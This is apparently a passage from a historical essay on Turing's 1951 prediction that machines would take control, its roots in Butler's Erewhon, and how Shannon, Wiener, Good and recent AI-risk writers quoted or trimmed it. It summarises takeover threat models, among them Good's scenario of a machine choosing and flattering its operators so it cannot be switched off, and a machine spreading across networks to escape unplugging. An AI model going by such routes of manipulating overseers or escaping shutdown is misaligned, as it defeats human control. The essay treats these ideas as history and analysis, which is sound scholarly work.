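Turing was less consistent about dates. In the May 1951 broadcast, Jones reports, he thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that it would be very hard to tell from a man. A year later he said that no computer would pass his test for at least a hundred years. In the lecture he said that machines "would not take long" to outstrip us, but he was counting from when machine thinking began, so this does not conflict with either date or with the thousand years in the broadcast.

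One reason to doubt that Turing meant the prediction seriously is that he was trying to win people over, and propagandists exaggerate. His friend Robin Gandy, a mathematical logician, said that Turing intended the 1950 paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda to make people take machine intelligence seriously. But telling the public that the machines he wanted to build would end up in control was more likely to hurt his cause than to help it, especially after a critic had used *Erewhon* against him in *The Times*. That makes it more believable that he meant what he said.

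The joke about jobs is also compatible with a serious forecast. Turing tells the intellectuals not to worry about unemployment, because they will have plenty to do trying to understand the machines. Two sentences later he tells them that the machines will be in charge. The joke works only if the listener takes that forecast at face value, because the humour lies in calming one fear and then predicting something worse.

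Turing therefore probably meant that machines would take control if people managed to build the kind he described. He was surer that they would surpass us, which he had been suggesting for years, than that they would take control, for which he relied on Butler's novel.

### No plan to stop it

If Turing was serious, it may seem odd that he suggested nothing to do about machines taking control. The professor in the Book of the Machines, by contrast, wants his country to halt all mechanical progress and destroy three centuries of inventions. Turing mentioned turning off the power, but only to say that we should feel humbled even if it worked. The mechanic in his 1951 lecture can return the machine to an earlier state, but he does this to correct faults, not to keep the machine subordinate. Turing even encouraged the research. He ended his 1950 paper by hoping that machines would eventually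 compete with men in all purely intellectual fields, and asked whether to start with chess or with teaching a machine English.

Turing's failure to propose precautions could be a sign that he was joking, since people who expect to lose control of something usually try to prevent it. But someone can seriously predict that machines will take control without welcoming it or having a plan, and Turing had other possible reasons for not proposing precautions. He thought the danger might be centuries away. He may not have thought the outcome very bad, since the consequences he names are mostly feelings, such as humiliation, anxiety and unease. He was also arguing mainly with people who thought no machine could ever think, and they had no reason to discuss precautions. He never says whether any of these was his reason.

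Turing did ask for restraint on one point in the May 1951 broadcast, where he hoped that nobody would put great effort into giving machines distinctively human features unrelated to intellect, such as the shape of the human body. He thought such attempts were futile and that the results would have something like "the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers". He thought trying to make a machine that thinks was "in a different category".

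## How later writers on AI risk have used the passage

Turing's 1951 lecture first appeared in print in 1959, in his mother's biography of him. Before then, few people who hadn't heard the lecture could have known what he said, so anyone who wrote about machines taking control probably got the idea elsewhere, unless they had heard Turing speak or seen a typescript.

### Shannon, Wiener and Good

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, opened his October 1953 paper *Computers and Automata* with Butler's *Erewhon*. The paper surveyed what computers could do besides arithmetic. Shannon called the machine chapters a "witty parody" of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, but added that a reader of the day would find them "disturbingly prophetic" because computers and control systems were taking on the functions of animals and people to a greater degree than Butler had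 imagined. He did not say that machines would rule anybody. He noted that the brain had about a million times as many active elements as the largest computer, and that the computers of 1953 looked like "idiot savants" outside long calculations.

Shannon had met Turing during the war, and his survey explains Turing's 1936 paper at some length. The article just before his in the same journal lists Turing's 1950 paper, whose bibliography names the *Erewhon* chapters. Turing may therefore have prompted Shannon to go back to Butler. But Shannon could easily have thought of Butler without him, since a monk and a medical journal had both brought up *Erewhon* in the 1949 argument over thinking machines.

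Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), could in principle have read the lecture, since the biography came out in 1959. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) adapts a talk he gave in Chicago that December. It names Butler several times but never mentions Turing. Wiener complains that people who think machines can never be original have "flatly contradicted" Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Later he warns that "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler" is coming nearer. Like Turing, he treats the satire as a real prediction, but Turing never called the outcome a catastrophe.

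Wiener also argues for the step that Turing left to Butler. He describes checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programmer could still switch such a program off, but he no longer fully controlled how it played. A faster machine doing something more important could cause harm before anyone understood what it was doing, so people might realize too late that they should turn it off. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could have switched it off at any time, but he goes bankrupt because he didn't stop production six months earlier. The mechanic in Turing's lecture could restore an earlier state of the machine, but he too would have to know that something had gone wrong.

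Wiener adds that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposes that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. This partly answers the objection that ministers stay in charge of cleverer advisers, though Wiener gives no actual case.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, is the most likely of the three to have heard the idea from Turing himself, because he worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker. But Good mentions neither Turing nor Butler in the famous paragraph of his 1965 paper, and his argument differs from Turing's. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.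 The machines in Turing's lecture improve by learning and by talking to each other, not by designing their successors.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, quotes two other passages by Good. In 1959 Good had already described the intelligence explosion, and he said the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained why people could not rely on cutting off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. Even a machine with only a typewriter could begin this way, since it needs only to give advice that people follow.

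Muehlhauser also quotes a 1966 argument by a writer named Cade about national rivalry. Cade argued that a government would get worse advice if it limited the information it gave the machine, but would in effect hand over the country if it gave the machine everything. He expected nations to give it everything anyway, because otherwise they would be dominated by a nation that had. The professor in *Erewhon* makes a similar point about competition between mill owners.

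These writers could therefore have reached the idea of machine control from Butler and their own work, without the 1951 lecture. Later writers did not usually credit Turing either. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* refers to Good and the mathematician John von Neumann. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument for an intelligence explosion to Good's 1965 article. An extract from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, published on Gizmodo, describes Good's argument as "rarely left out" of discussions of the subject. Turing's lecture looks more like a forerunner recognised afterwards than a source people used, although Turing and Good could have discussed the idea without leaving a printed record.

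### What the quotations leave out

Muehlhauser's timeline has the lecture as its entry for 1951. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on how states should handle very capable AI, quotes a few words from the lecture. The Information Age news article *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* also quotes a few words. All three omit the words "for the sake of argument", the joke about intellectuals' jobs, and the reference to *Erewhon*.

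| Source | What it quotes | Further cuts or additions | What the quotation supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | Machines soon outstrip us; we should expect them to take control | Cuts the machines' not dying and their conversations | An early date for the idea of a rapid machine takeover |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Machines soon outstrip us | Cuts the control sentence entirely | The idea that AI could rapidly improve AI |
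| Information Age | We should expect machines to take control | Cuts all the reasons; adds a line from the 1950 paper | A present-day warning |

None of them includes words from the May 1951 broadcast. But Information Age dates the sentence only to "a talk in 1951", which could also describe the broadcast. A reader who looked up the broadcast by mistake would find Turing more cautious, since he said there that the danger might never come.

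Leaving out "for the sake of argument" turns Turing's conditional claim into a flat prediction. This distorts his reasoning more than his opinion, because he did believe that such machines were possible. But he also told Worsley that people might never find the right program, and readers of the short quotations would not guess that he had any doubts.

The lecture's best hint of how people might lose control is in Turing's joke about jobs, where he mentions trying to understand what the machines were trying to say. The joke is easy to cut because it looks like an aside, but cutting it removes that hint and makes Turing sound more solemn than he was.

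Muehlhauser's second ellipsis removes two of Turing's premises, that the machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. In the shortened version, "therefore" directly follows the claim that machines would outstrip us, as if greater intelligence were enough to give them control. In his heading, Muehlhauser also describes a potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover. Turing's "would not take long" refers to machines becoming more intelligent than people. He says only that they would take control "at some stage", which might be centuries later.

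Turing wrote about what would happen once the machine thinking method had started, but *Superintelligence Strategy* presents his remark as being about "a machine with human capabilities". The paper uses the quotation to introduce intelligence recursion, its term for AI improving AI. This use has some basis, because Turing did imagine a machine that might find a better rule for making decisions by studying its own memory. Good's argument fits the idea much better, because his machines build other machines.

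The same paper warns that loss of control can happen structurally, as society gradually hands decisions to automated systems that become indispensable. It also says that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Dependence and competition are the two main parts of the professor's case in *Erewhon*. The part of Turing's passage that the paper omits would have supported this warning better than the part it quotes supports its point about recursion.

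Without the clause about Butler, other readers find it harder to tell what Turing meant by "take control" and may picture a revolt. Turing specified the way Butler describes, in which mostly comfortable people slowly lose their independence.

Information Age does end the quotation there, and follows it with Turing's remark that we can see "plenty that needs to be done". That line comes from the end of the 1950 paper, where Turing is discussing how to build an intelligent machine. Next to the control sentence, it sounds like a call for precautions, which Turing did not make. His nephew, Sir John, makes that call in the article, arguing that nobody could unplug a machine able to spread itself across computer networks and that people should prepare now. His argument depends on machines communicating with one another. Turing had mentioned machines conversing in the sentence just before the one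 the article quotes, but he was not thinking of escape.

### Turing as an authority

In 1951, when computers were few and broke down constantly, Turing, who understood them as well as anyone alive, said that their successors would take control. The passage is therefore good evidence against the claims that AI companies invented the idea to advertise their products and that only people ignorant of computers have believed it.

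Turing's authority gives much less reason to believe the forecast itself. An expert's word is most useful when the expert has seen something others have not, and Turing had never seen a machine learn in the way he described. He was an expert on what machines can compute, but the gap in his argument concerns how people come to give up power, and on that he deferred to Butler, a novelist. Other people who knew the early computers well, including Hartree, played down talk of electronic brains, though their opinions do not prove Turing wrong either.

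*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI's threat to human survival, calls most thinking about human-level AI before 2000 "extremely speculative" and gives Turing's 1950 paper as an example.

A writer may fairly quote Turing just to stop people from dismissing the worry unheard. But readers who are then willing to listen need the reasons for it, and the short quotations leave most of them out.

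When a commenter doubted that the timeline had been worth the effort, Muehlhauser answered that such history can reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help estimate how often people arrive at conclusions about AI risk independently. The Butler clause affects that estimate. Muehlhauser lists Butler under 1863 and Turing under 1951, and without the clause they look like two separate discoveries, but Turing names Butler's book as his model for machine control. Turing had his own reasons for thinking machines would outstrip us, so he is more independent of Butler on that point.

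### Fiction and recurrent panic

Butler's precedent can also count against the worry about machines taking control. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the fear of robots taking over the world is older than computers, and says that the assumptions in the "powerful narrative" of superintelligence have not been investigated in detail. One assumption is that a superintelligent machine might not be benevolent. Kantian philosophers have argued that the more rational a being is, the better it understands morality and the better it can act on it. Those who warn of superintelligence usually answer that intelligence and morality are independent.

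Turing doesn't discuss whether the machines would be benevolent, and his forecast that they would take control doesn't strictly depend on it. The contented citizens in *Erewhon* expect machines to rule them kindly. Anyone who quotes Turing as having predicted a disaster does need to assume the machines wouldn't be benevolent, because being governed by benevolent machines might not be a disaster.

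Critics who see fear of AI as a recurring panic can cite Butler directly. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints his first letter on machines and sums up his prediction of what will succeed mankind as "hostile creatures". But in the letter, the machines look after people as people look after their animals, and the only hostility is Butler's demand for war against the machines. People worried about AI also circulate the letter. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had revived interest in it on social media. According to the summary, Butler later publicly embraced his position. He did acknowledge the letter, but he came to believe the rival view, that machines are extra limbs.

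The relaxed Erewhonians spoke of ten thousand years and Turing, in the May 1951 broadcast, of one thousand. Neither period has run out, so these forecasts don't yet count as false alarms, though a long record of false alarms would be a reason to doubt the next one. The age of the fear is weak evidence either way, because people could have repeated it for 160 years out of habit or because the reasons for it kept getting stronger.

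Critics have a better argument in that Turing, who had loved *Erewhon* since his teens, cites it at the step for which he gives no argument of his own. Machine control may have seemed a natural ending to him because he had read a vivid story about it. This is a reason to give his word less weight on machine control, but not on machines becoming more intelligent than people, which he does argue for. It doesn't show that his conclusion about control is false. Butler's points about dependence and competition can be tested like any other claims about how people behave, and Wiener's point about speed doesn't depend on the story.

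The Singularity Institute, the AI risk research group that Muehlhauser then led, answered the charge of fiction differently. It agreed that a "robot rebellion" by resentful machines belongs to science fiction, but said that indifference is the more plausible danger, because machines may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to survive. This is a good reply to people who think AI risk requires angry robots, but it describes a different danger from the one Turing pointed to, since the machines in *Erewhon* take control while keeping people fed.
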